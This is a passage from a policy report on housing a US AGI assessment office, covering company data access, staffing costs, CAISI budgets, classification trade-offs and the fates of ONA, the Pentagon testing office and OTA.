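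Companies also care who else will see their data. The center's officials were already reporting informally to a White House office in November, and a company that was happy to deal with a standards agency may be less open if it thinks its figures will go to that office, the Pentagon, or the CIA.

Commerce could send the office only summary figures, for example that AI had sped up research by 50 to 150 percent at the three leading companies. This would protect most trade secrets and be enough for many of the office's calculations. But the office couldn't tell whether one company was far ahead of the others, or whether all three had measured the same thing.

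It would be better for two or three of the office's analysts to work at the Commerce center under its confidentiality rules. There they could read the underlying records, question the testers, and write the American part of the assessment before any material left the building. Companies would agree in advance which figures could appear in a classified paper for the president, and could check their accuracy without seeing the paper's conclusions.

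With an arrangement like this, the office could use the center's data without being in the Commerce Department. Both the office and the Commerce center would still need the companies' consent, or a law, to get the internal records.

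## Technical staff and money

A company's records would be of little use to an office that couldn't tell when they were misleading. If a developer reported that AI had doubled the pace of its research, the office's staff would have to ask what the company counted as research and whether new chips could explain the change. Few people can do this well, and many of them work for the developers.

### A staff of about thirty

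Nobody appears to have published a staffing plan for a long-range AGI office. A plausible plan would call for about 30 people, more than twice as many as ONA had, because the office would have to check technical claims itself as well as commission studies.

| Staff | Number | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers and engineers | 8 | Checking companies' figures; estimating research speed-up and how fast know-how spreads |
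| China analysts | 5 | Beijing's plans, Chinese developers, and supplies of chips and electricity |
| Military analysts | 5 | The value of a lead in war; running war games |
| Economists | 4 | Effects on growth, wages and trade |
| Forecasters | 3 | Conditional forecasts, and a record of which ones came true |
| Director, editors, security and support staff | 5 | Running the office and keeping its papers short |

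IFP estimates the full cost of a technical federal employee at about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. At that rate, a staff of 30 would cost $10.5 million a year. The office might also need $6 million for outside studies and war games, $2 million for computing and AI models, and $1.5 million for data, travel and secure rooms. The total would be $20 million a year.

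The allowance for studies is based on ONA's budget, which was about $10 million to $20 million a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. A dozen people at IFP's rate would have cost $4.2 million, leaving roughly $6 million to $16 million for contracts. The $20 million estimate could easily be off by a third, since a few large war games would change it a lot. But doubling the pay of the eight machine-learning researchers would add only $2.8 million, which Congress could afford if federal pay rules allowed the higher salaries.

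A first team of 15 borrowed analysts would need much less new money, because their home agencies could keep paying them. IFP thinks borrowed staff couldn't sustain even a limited version of the Commerce center, but they would be enough to write one short paper.

### What each home has now

A new body has no staff or budget to compare, so the table uses the White House science office as a benchmark, with figures from the House Science Committee (2026). The pay figures come from two job notices, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM)'s *Mission Engineer*, which is for a Pentagon post.

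| Home | Staff | Budget | AI specialists | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONA | About a dozen (March 2025) | $10 million to $20 million a year (March 2025) | No public count | Up to $187,093 for a Pentagon engineer (December 2026) |
| Intelligence community | A little over 1,000 in the DNI's office (July 2026); most agencies' numbers are secret | Secret for most agencies | No public count | The CIA and the NSA have their own personnel systems |
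| Commerce center | Part of NIST's 93 AI posts (fiscal 2026) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | No separate count | Up to $195,200 for an AI scientist (December 2025) |
| National laboratories | More than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers (2024) | None specifically for AGI assessment | No public count | Contractor salaries, outside the federal pay scale |
| New body | None; the science office has 33 posts (fiscal 2026) | None; the science office has $8.0 million (fiscal 2026) | None | Whatever Congress allows |

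The laboratories are far weaker than their staff of 40,000 suggests, because most of those people aren't AI specialists and already have other work. More money for AI is also uncertain. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that Darío Gil had spent months making the case for it to Congress.

The Commerce center probably has the most relevant technical staff, but it would need other experts too. NIST requests 34 new posts at the center in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, mostly for AI researchers, testers, computer scientists and cyberattack specialists. The listed job titles include no economists, China analysts or forecasters. *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) describes a similar search for engineers, biologists and cyber experts, although the planned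 work includes reports on how US and foreign AI is developing.

### Why the center's budget varies from source to source

Published figures for the center range from $10 million to $28 million because they measure different things:

- $10 million is the most that Congress let the center have in fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording, "up to $10,000,000", from an agreement that gave NIST at least $55 million for all its AI work.
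- $15 million is IFP's figure. It adds half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which the center could spend over two years.
- $20 million is what Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize each year from 2027 to 2032. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.
- $27 million is the president's request for fiscal 2027, made up of $11 million in existing funding and a $16 million increase.
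- $28 million appears in Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation of the same request. They seem to have counted the whole $17 million rise in NIST's AI budget since 2026, while the formal request first sets aside about $0.9 million for inflation.

In November 2026, a month after fiscal 2027 began, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News still listed the center's allocation as $10 million a year. The story said this was about one-eighth of the budget of the center's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

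### The $84 million estimate

IFP added up what the center would need to carry out its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. It talked to people at leading AI testing organizations and compared the center's staffing with theirs. The last column below shows each cost divided by $350,000.

| Work | Cost a year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government and working with leading researchers | $3.5 million | 10 |
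| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI worldwide and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |

These four items come to $52 million. IFP then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, 10 percent of pay for other overhead, and, on top of that subtotal, 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. If $S$ is the cost of support staff in millions of dollars, the total is

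$$(52 + S)\times 1.10\times 1.18$$

With $S$ between 5.2 and 8.7, this gives about $74 million to $79 million, a little below IFP's "up to $84M". The 1.8 multiplier already covers many of NIST's running costs, so the extra 10 percent may count some of them twice. But IFP uses one salary for everyone, which it admits is too low for senior researchers.

The biggest cost, developing tests, might shrink after a few years, because IFP expects a finished test to go many years without a major update. Monitoring is the closest to an AGI office's work, but much of its $13.7 million would pay for running tests. So the $84 million would pay for a center that could supply an AGI office with good evidence, and the office itself would cost about another $20 million.

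IFP also priced a limited center at $26 million, almost exactly what the president requested. It points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. NIST expects the extra money to raise the number of published testing reports in 2027 from four to eight. That target looks doubtful while the center isn't publishing its research.

Obernolte had already said in January 2026 that the center probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call reported that the amendment he withdrew in June would have written that sum into H.R. 9363, though he said nobody could yet know the exact amount. IFP's estimate and the British institute's budget both suggest that Obernolte's figure is about right for a full testing center, but none of the three is evidence that an assessment office needs that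 much.

### Federal pay and ways around it

The top federal salary for most technical staff is a small fraction of what an experienced researcher can earn at a frontier developer, where much of the pay is often in shares. The $195,200 that IFP cites is the 2025 maximum on the standard federal pay scale in Washington. NIST budgeted less than that for its 34 new posts, with salaries for the most senior ones averaging $169,279.

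Special hiring and pay authorities can get a particular person into government faster or at a better salary, but none of them comes close to the best company offers. NIST can pay a few senior scientists above the standard scale. H.R. 9363 would let the center hire "critical technical experts", although it caps their number, and Obernolte offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. Agencies can also hire into the excepted service, which frees them from many of the usual competitive procedures.

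The laboratories have more freedom because their contractors employ the scientists. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets other federal offices borrow people from universities, some nonprofits and federally funded research centers, who stay on their employer's payroll. An AGI office in Washington could therefore borrow a laboratory scientist at a laboratory salary. It couldn't use the act to borrow an OpenAI engineer, because companies don't qualify.

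The British institute's experience shows that recruitment depends on more than pay. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and the upper end is close to the American maximum. Yet its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute can offer them early access to leading models, priority on government supercomputers and long-term funding. Some of its success may reflect lower salaries in London than in San Francisco, but an American office with unreliable funding and no access to unreleased models would struggle to recruit even if it paid more.

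### Tech Force, the reserve and fellowships

OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. Alder (2026) reports in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* that agencies had hired about 200 people by May, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the goal of 1,000 for the first group. One federal technology official blamed the slow start on lengthy onboarding, and another said the preference for veterans made hiring difficult.

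Tech Force could fill an AGI office's junior posts, since eight engineers would be a tiny share of even its present 500. Kupor, OPM's director, also plans more recruiting for particular departments. The Pentagon already has its own version, which *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) described in June.

Tech Force is much less useful for recruiting senior staff. A 26-year-old programmer could rebuild a company's calculations but might not know which question the company had avoided. Two-year terms are also awkward for an office that has to compare its 2031 findings with those from 2027, particularly if new staff spend months waiting for clearances. However, the Pentagon notice allows an extension to four years, and *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier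 for fellows to stay.

NSPM-11 directed OPM in June to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which Horizon describes as a vetted pool of outside experts the government can call on when needed. A reserve would suit sudden questions. If a Chinese developer released a surprisingly good model, the office could bring in three specialists for two weeks to work out how the developer had trained it. But reservists wouldn't be there in ordinary months, when somebody still has to notice changes such as a company counting its chips differently.

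Outside fellowships can fill a gap before Congress funds a permanent post. Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June to move experienced technical and policy people into federal offices quickly. The Commerce center also accepts guest researchers and works with nonprofits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. If a private donor pays a fellow, the office should disclose that to its readers, because donors who fund AI policy usually have views on it.

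### Staff who come from the companies

Analysts who have worked for a developer may still own its shares or hope to return when their two years end. They might also overestimate its research and underestimate its rivals', even without a financial motive.

Federal law bars employees from working on particular matters that would affect their own finances. A broad paper on US and Chinese AI might not count as a particular matter, so the law could let an analyst with a large holding in a frontier developer help write it. Agencies don't always ask about such holdings. The Pentagon's job notice for a mission engineer, who would advise senior leaders on research investments, requires a top-secret clearance but no financial disclosure.

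An AGI office should require disclosure from everyone, including reservists and fellows, and make analysts sell their shares in AI companies before they see companies' records. A ban on working for a developer for a year afterward would protect the records further, but it would also put off good candidates. A precaution less likely to put them off is to have someone with no ties to a company check any finding about it. The office could usually manage this with eight technical staff, but often not with two.

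### Buying expertise, and using AI

ONA's record suggests that the office would not have to employ all the experts it needed. ONA influenced decisions on bombers and on China with about a dozen people, because it could hire an economist for one study and a retired submarine commander for one war game without requiring either to take a permanent federal job. If the office did have to employ all its experts, staffing might decide where to put it, and the Commerce center or a laboratory would have a large advantage.

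Contracts work less well for judging AI companies. Access and conflicts of interest are problems, and the office also has to know enough to write a good question and recognize a bad answer. ONA's staff could generally do this for military studies, but a dozen strategists with no machine-learning experience might accept a consultant's estimate of research speed-up because a chart made it look convincing. A small technical team would prevent many such mistakes, and any of the five homes could probably recruit one if Congress gave it suitable pay authority. Staffing therefore matters less in choosing a home than access to company data, which is much harder to transfer.

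AI tools strengthen the case for a small office. AI agents can already do much of the work that once took a team of junior analysts, such as searching thousands of Chinese procurement notices for chip purchases or rerunning Gan's equation under hundreds of assumptions. They can also do a first read of the long test records that evaluators have to check. IFP based its staffing on existing organizations and allowed only 8 percent for computing, so an office that relied heavily on AI would probably need fewer people and more computing than IFP's formula gives.

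AI agents can't supply figures that a company has kept secret. The best agents also come from the companies the office would assess, so analysts could run the same question through models from two or three developers and look into any differences. Someone would still have to check the results, and checking 50 plausible estimates that an agent produced overnight could easily take all eight researchers a week.

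## What classification gives and costs

An AGI office would need secret intelligence on Chinese developers, but machine-learning researchers who joined it might wait most of a year to see anything secret. The more of its work the office kept secret, the fewer people could point out its mistakes.

### How the rules work

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, governs most classified information. It sets three levels according to how much a leak would hurt national security: damage for confidential information, serious damage for secret, and "exceptionally grave" damage for top secret. Intelligence agencies also divide their most sensitive reports into compartments, and analysts need separate permission for each one. An analyst who can read a Chinese developer's intercepted calls may not be allowed to read reports from a spy in the same company.

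Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company's figures on its own research therefore don't become classified just because they matter to national security. The order also forbids classifying information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. That rule should keep officials from classifying an AGI paper because its findings are unwelcome, but outsiders can hardly enforce it if they can't read the paper.

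A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear information. Facts about designing nuclear weapons or making the material for them are Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. The Energy Department grants its own clearances for this information, the highest of which is Q. Analysts with top secret clearances from another agency may need further approval before they can read a weapons laboratory's findings.

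AI could make the nuclear secrecy rules harder to apply, because a model might derive part of a bomb design from public physics. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had used no secret documents. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the courts never settled whether the law covers secrets that private people work out on their own.

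Clearance applicants must let investigators look into their finances, travel, foreign contacts and criminal record. A top secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2025, and people with relatives abroad often waited longer. Analysts on loan from other agencies would usually bring their clearances with them.

Cleared staff read compartmented material in secure rooms, where they can't bring phones and the computers have no ordinary internet connection. They can't try a new public model there on the day it is released, because someone first has to approve it and install it on a classified network.

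### What each home can handle

| Home | Secret material it can handle now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ONA | Top secret military plans and intelligence, if the revived office kept its old access | Companies' records |
| Intelligence community | All levels, including compartments | Some US military plans; most company records |
| Commerce center | It leads only unclassified tests, but can work with agencies that run classified ones | Its own classified program |
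| National laboratories | Restricted Data and other secrets at the weapons laboratories; much less at most science laboratories | Compartmented intelligence outside the laboratories' own projects |
| New body | None until it has cleared staff and a secure room | Everything, unless it borrows both |

The Commerce center is the weakest of the existing homes on this test, because NIST has it lead only unclassified evaluations. H.R. 9363 would lift that limit. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes one team that already writes briefings and memos on the AI landscape for officials, and another whose audience includes the intelligence agencies. So the center could probably take on classified work without changing its methods much, but it would need more cleared staff and secure rooms.

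### What secrecy makes possible

Suppose an American company discovers a training method that makes its models much better at AI research. A spy then reports that a Chinese developer has started using something similar, and government testers find that models trained this way are also very good at building cyberattacks. The company won't publish its method, the spy's agency can't risk exposing the spy, and attackers could use the test result to choose which models to steal. Only analysts who can read all three would realize that the company's lead may be gone and that a dangerous ability is spreading.

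Even a one-sentence conclusion can expose a source if only a few people in Beijing knew the fact behind it. An office that had to publish everything would therefore get little from the intelligence agencies.

Companies might also share more with an office that can keep secrets, although a classified paper can still have many readers in government.

### The June order to stop publishing

The Commerce center's experience in 2026 is the best recent evidence of how secrecy affects AI assessment. The main events were these:

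- **June 2:** President Trump signed the executive order that set up a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking ability.
- **June 9:** The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models.
- **June 26:** Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House to object.
- **July 17:** The center released its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it had finished on July 8.
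- **Late July:** The center and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.
- **August 13:** Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary why officials had blocked the center's reports.
- **November 24:** The center published draft guidance on testing and asked for comments.

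Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause was to last while the government carried out the June order, and the center could keep testing models internally. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

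Security may not have been the only motive, since whoever controls the testing also has an interest in controlling the results. Some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, and the Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

In his letter, Budd (2026) accepted much of the security argument. He praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and warned that adversaries could steal American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the center work with the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible", which left officials plenty of room to keep research secret. His press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research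 on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was blunter than the letter.

The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks after Budd's letter, but the letter may not have prompted it. The administration had already told the center, in its AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and officials may never have meant the pause to cover them. The pause had not yet run out, because the government didn't finish the framework required by the June order until about two weeks after the assessment appeared.

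The assessment includes hacking scores for Mythos Preview, although worries about Mythos had reportedly helped cause the pause. CAISI kept some test material private, including its 30 malicious cyber requests. The biology results show how often a model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. This is a sensible compromise because it lets policymakers compare models without giving attackers instructions.

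As of early December 2026, the center does not appear to have published a report devoted to an American model since the pause. Khanna (2026) also cited reports that it had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, and the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on either. The reported security worries can't explain this omission, because knowing that a chatbot avoids discussing Tiananmen Square wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The center may have dropped those tests for another reason.

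The center still publishes methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much AI improves people's performance on a task, and is open for comment until February 22. Outsiders can therefore help improve these methods, though they can't see many of the results.

### What secrecy costs

Jake Taylor, who set up the Commerce center and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that safety benchmarks should be public and easy to interpret. Taylor contrasts AI companies' hacking incidents with an OpenAI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that anyone could check. A secret test score is much harder to check than a proof, because only a few cleared people can rerun the test.

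The GLM-5.2 assessment shows how publication helps. The center notes under its results that its scores on one software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in setup. The center could notice this only because other evaluators publish their scores. If everyone kept their results secret, an official could easily mistake a difference in setup for a difference between two countries' models.

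Classification also excludes many AI researchers, because the government rarely lets noncitizens see classified information and never lets them see top secret material. Immigrants who have become citizens can get clearances, but having family in China can make the process slow and uncertain. This is a serious loss for an office that has to understand Chinese developers, because some of the best-informed people studied or worked with their engineers. Keeping the work unclassified wouldn't be enough to let noncitizens join, because the Commerce center also requires its employees to be US citizens.

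Companies and Congress also learn less, as the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models shows. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that big companies had read the rules but that officials had largely left out open-source developers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says senators had to write to the administration to ask about the rules. Budd's letter about the center likewise relied on a newspaper report of the instruction.

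The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the framework on September 1, but the lawsuit has revealed very little. The White House science office first released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything blacked out. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that on October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework itself. For the framework, the government cited three exemptions, covering classified information, material that other laws protect and internal deliberations, so declassifying it wouldn't be enough to get it published.

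This secrecy could also affect work with allies. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside knows whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, evaluating American models jointly with the British institute could become much harder.

Errors can also last longer in secret papers. When officials classify a document, they normally set a date for declassifying it, often 10 or 25 years ahead. If an AGI office wrote a secret forecast this year about 2030, outside experts might not see the reasoning until 2036 or 2051, too late to prevent any harm the forecast caused.

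### Publishing part of the work

The office could reduce these costs by deciding separately how to protect each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Protection it needs | What the office could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models that anyone can download | Private test questions | Scores, methods and the gap in months |
| Dangerous abilities of unreleased models | Classification, at least until defenders have prepared | The general danger, with details later |
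| Companies' research records | Confidentiality agreements | Ranges covering several companies |
| Intelligence on Chinese developers | Classification, often in compartments | Some judgments, with the level of confidence |
| Nuclear weapons findings | Q clearances and secure laboratories | Little beyond the fact that a test took place |

The simplest mixture is a classified report with a public version. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military is a good precedent, because Congress has required both versions since 2000. In 2020 the public version estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads and would at least double that number within ten years. The 2021 edition projected at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. Between the two editions, outside researchers found fields of new missile silos in commercial satellite images, which the 2021 edition described. Readers could see how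 much the estimate had changed and compare it with independent evidence. An AGI office could likewise publish its estimate of the American lead every year.

Public versions can also mislead. In October 2002 the government issued an unclassified paper based on its secret estimate of Iraq's weapons, but left out many of the estimate's caveats. The paper mentioned that "some" specialists thought the aluminum tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that the Energy Department was among them, so readers couldn't tell how seriously to take the objection. An AGI office should have the same analysts write both versions, and keep the confidence levels and dissents in the public one wherever that wouldn't expose a source.

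Another option is an open office with a small cleared annex. Most of the staff would study public evidence in ordinary rooms, publish their methods and consult foreign researchers. Perhaps ten cleared colleagues would then add intelligence and secret test results to that work in a secure room nearby. New staff could start useful work while waiting for clearances. The Commerce center would suit the open part, since it already publishes methods and has offices in Washington and San Francisco.

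The two parts could disagree. The open staff might estimate an eight-month American lead while the annex had good evidence that the lead was only two months. If the office published the eight-month figure, it would knowingly mislead the public, but if it suddenly withdrew the figure, Beijing might guess that the office had a source. The director could publish a wider range and say that some evidence was secret, but even that would be a hint.

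A few outside experts with clearances should read both parts before each major report. They couldn't explain every objection in public, but the office could publish their names and whether they agreed with the main conclusion. It could also set a date for reviewing what it had kept secret, perhaps six months after each report. By then, companies may have fixed the weakness that made a test result dangerous to release.

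## Influence on policy and protection from pressure

Outside reviewers can catch mistakes in an AGI assessment, but they can't make an official act on it. The office's papers have to reach officials who have the power to act, and reach them before they decide. The office also has to survive telling those officials things they don't want to hear, which may be hardest where the officials are most powerful.

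### Readers and decisions

NNCTA thinks the government needs better technical analysis to divide up research budgets, subsidize industries such as chipmaking, set export controls and judge risks to national security. An AGI office could also help with intelligence, regulation and diplomacy. Different people make each of these decisions:

- Budgets: the departments, the White House budget office and Congress decide whether to buy, for example, a warship that would enter service in 2036.
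- Export controls: the Commerce Department decides which chips companies may sell to China, and would want to know how much its limits lengthen the American lead.
- Intelligence priorities: the DNI decides what the agencies should try hardest to find out, such as whether Beijing has ordered a crash program.
- Regulation: Congress and any future regulator decide what companies must reveal and how fast they may go.
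- Diplomacy: the president decides whether to offer China an agreement, and the terms would depend partly on whether the lead is growing.

| Home | First readers | Decisions it could inform most directly |
|---|---|---|
| ONA | The secretary and deputy secretary of defense | Military budgets |
| Intelligence community | The president, the cabinet and the congressional intelligence committees | Intelligence priorities and diplomacy |
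| Commerce center | The commerce secretary and White House technology officials | Export controls and regulation |
| National laboratories | The energy secretary and whichever agency sponsors the work | Research budgets |
| New body | Whoever its charter names, probably the president's senior staff | Any of the five, if other departments have to respond to it |

The intelligence agencies have the most powerful readers. The Commerce center is closest to export controls because one secretary oversees both, but it would be awkward for a paper concluding that chip limits had failed to go first to the official responsible for them.

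A paper's influence also depends on when it comes out. The president normally sends Congress a budget in February, so a paper on military spending published in March would come out almost a year before the next one. The Commerce Department can change a chip rule in any month, so timing would matter less for a paper on chips.

Even powerful officials may not read the office's papers. A president could order departments to reply in writing, within 30 days, to any finding that bears on a decision they are about to make. Departments could still reject the finding, but someone would have to read it and give reasons.

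### The Commerce center and the White House

Three people led the Commerce center between April and July 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on November 8. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then also became the center's acting director. As of early December, the center appears to have no permanent director.

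The AP also reported that other people had left the center and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who requested anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

In October, Reuters had described what looks like the same arrangement, citing the news site The Information. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, to help manage the center. By October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the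 center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

Some critics told the AP that the White House might politicize decisions on issues from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and might alter or mute the center's findings to please the tech industry. Others argued that being closer to President Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

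More evidence so far supports the critics' view. Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who told the center in June to pause its public reports, about two months after Lutnick invited him to help run it. He may have had good security reasons, but the center was in a poor position to argue with one of its managers. The center's budget doesn't appear to have grown yet, though Congress hasn't settled spending for fiscal 2027, so an increase could still come.

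Speed is the better argument for the move. If the president had to decide over a weekend how to respond to a dangerous new model, a paper that first had to go through NIST and the Commerce Department would probably arrive too late. The official's complaint about coordination is plausible for the same reason.

But powerful patrons can leave suddenly. On November 20, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* that the White House had fired Cairncross and would replace him with the Pentagon's chief information officer. This came less than six weeks after the report that center officials would be working for Cairncross. An AGI office that depended on one or two sympathetic officials could lose its influence just as quickly.

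The arrangement's informality is probably a bigger problem than its closeness to the White House. If a White House aide asks the center to soften an estimate, there may be no record of the request and no rule on whether the aide was allowed to make it. The director's right under H.R. 9363 to go straight to the National Security Council would help, and an AGI office's charter could bar White House staff from editing its papers.

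Reporting to a senior official can also protect an office. ONA reported directly to the secretary of defense, which protected it from the armed services but not from a secretary who wanted it closed. An AGI office under the president would have similar protection from the departments but not from the president, whose policies would be the subject of many of its most important papers.

The intelligence agencies are at least as exposed to pressure. In June 2026 Bill Pulte, then the acting DNI, removed about 50 career and political staff in less than a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Removals on that scale could make the remaining analysts cautious, even if no one was removed over a finding.

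### The Pentagon's testing office

Hegseth could close ONA with a memo. A law might protect an AGI office from that, and the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation shows how much protection a law can give. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle's failures in Vietnam and an antiaircraft gun that failed its tests. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5. The office checks whether new weapons work and reports to both the secretary and Congress, according to an August letter from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

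The testing office's job is to deliver bad news. It has challenged the Army's claim that a hypersonic weapon was ready and documented reliability and software problems in the F-35 fighter, according to *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's weapons-testing watchdog*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop redundant work and anything the law did not require. He cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, and left it with 15 military personnel. He also eliminated all but one of the senior executive posts and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. His memo, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with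 hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), said nonessential functions were slowing the delivery of the best weapons to troops.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30. It found several kinds of damage:

- The remaining staff had more weapons programs than they could handle, including some in fields they didn't know well.
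- The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts don't explain all of this, because some programs had finished testing and the Pentagon had canceled others.
- When the contractors stopped work, staff lost access to test data for about two months.
- The office lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.
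- The loss of senior deputies weakened the office's standing with the armed services. The deputies had ranked roughly level with two-star generals.

Staff told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO did not report a case of this happening.

The office has recovered somewhat, but unevenly. GAO counted 45 civilian posts in January 2026. The cyber team fell from ten posts to five and then rose to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and had five in January.

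The law probably saved the testing office from ONA's fate, since the office still has a director and a legal duty to report. But Hegseth's order shows that a law mainly protects the tasks it names. The testing office's formal mandate doesn't cover weapons that the Pentagon buys through one of its fast-track procedures. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110.

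An AGI office could shrink in the same way. If its law required only an annual report on AI competition, a hostile official could cancel the war games, outside studies and work on company data, and keep only four people to write the report. Congress should name those tasks in the law and set a minimum number of staff. The office should also keep its own copy of its data, so that it wouldn't lose access for two months if a contract were canceled.

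Congress tried to repair the damage to the testing office. The defense law for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the lawmakers who wrote in August said this wasn't happening. Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the report had not arrived by May.

By July 31 the office's past annual reports had disappeared from its website. A month later, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending the public versions. The lawmakers argued that Congress had always intended the public to see the reports, but the passage they quoted only requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version. If Congress wanted the public to see an AGI office's findings, it should require the office by law to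 publish them.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did work much closer to an AGI office's. Congress created it in 1972 to provide early indications of the benefits and harms of new technologies, and it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes a design that looks very well protected:

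- Its board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party.
- The board appointed the director for a term of up to six years.
- Executive agencies had to give the office information when it asked.
- The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote.

That last power would be very useful to an AGI office, which could in principle use it to force a company to produce its research records. None of this stopped Congress from ending OTA's funding in 1995.

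Money was part of the reason. Congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative branch budget, and OTA had 190 employees and cost about $22 million a year. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, said OTA had "done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work.

OTA was also slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, recalled that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Such delays would be an even more serious problem for an AGI assessment.

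Some Republicans thought OTA was biased too. In 1984 the conservative Heritage Foundation praised OTA's quality controls but accused at least one of its divisions of trying to discredit President Reagan's planned missile shield. Experts from Los Alamos questioned the technical accuracy of OTA's study, while three reviewers chosen by OTA's director commended it. Representative Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, said decades later that OTA had merely reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. The suspicion of bias lasted, and a 2004 article called it the main reason Republicans opposed bringing OTA back.

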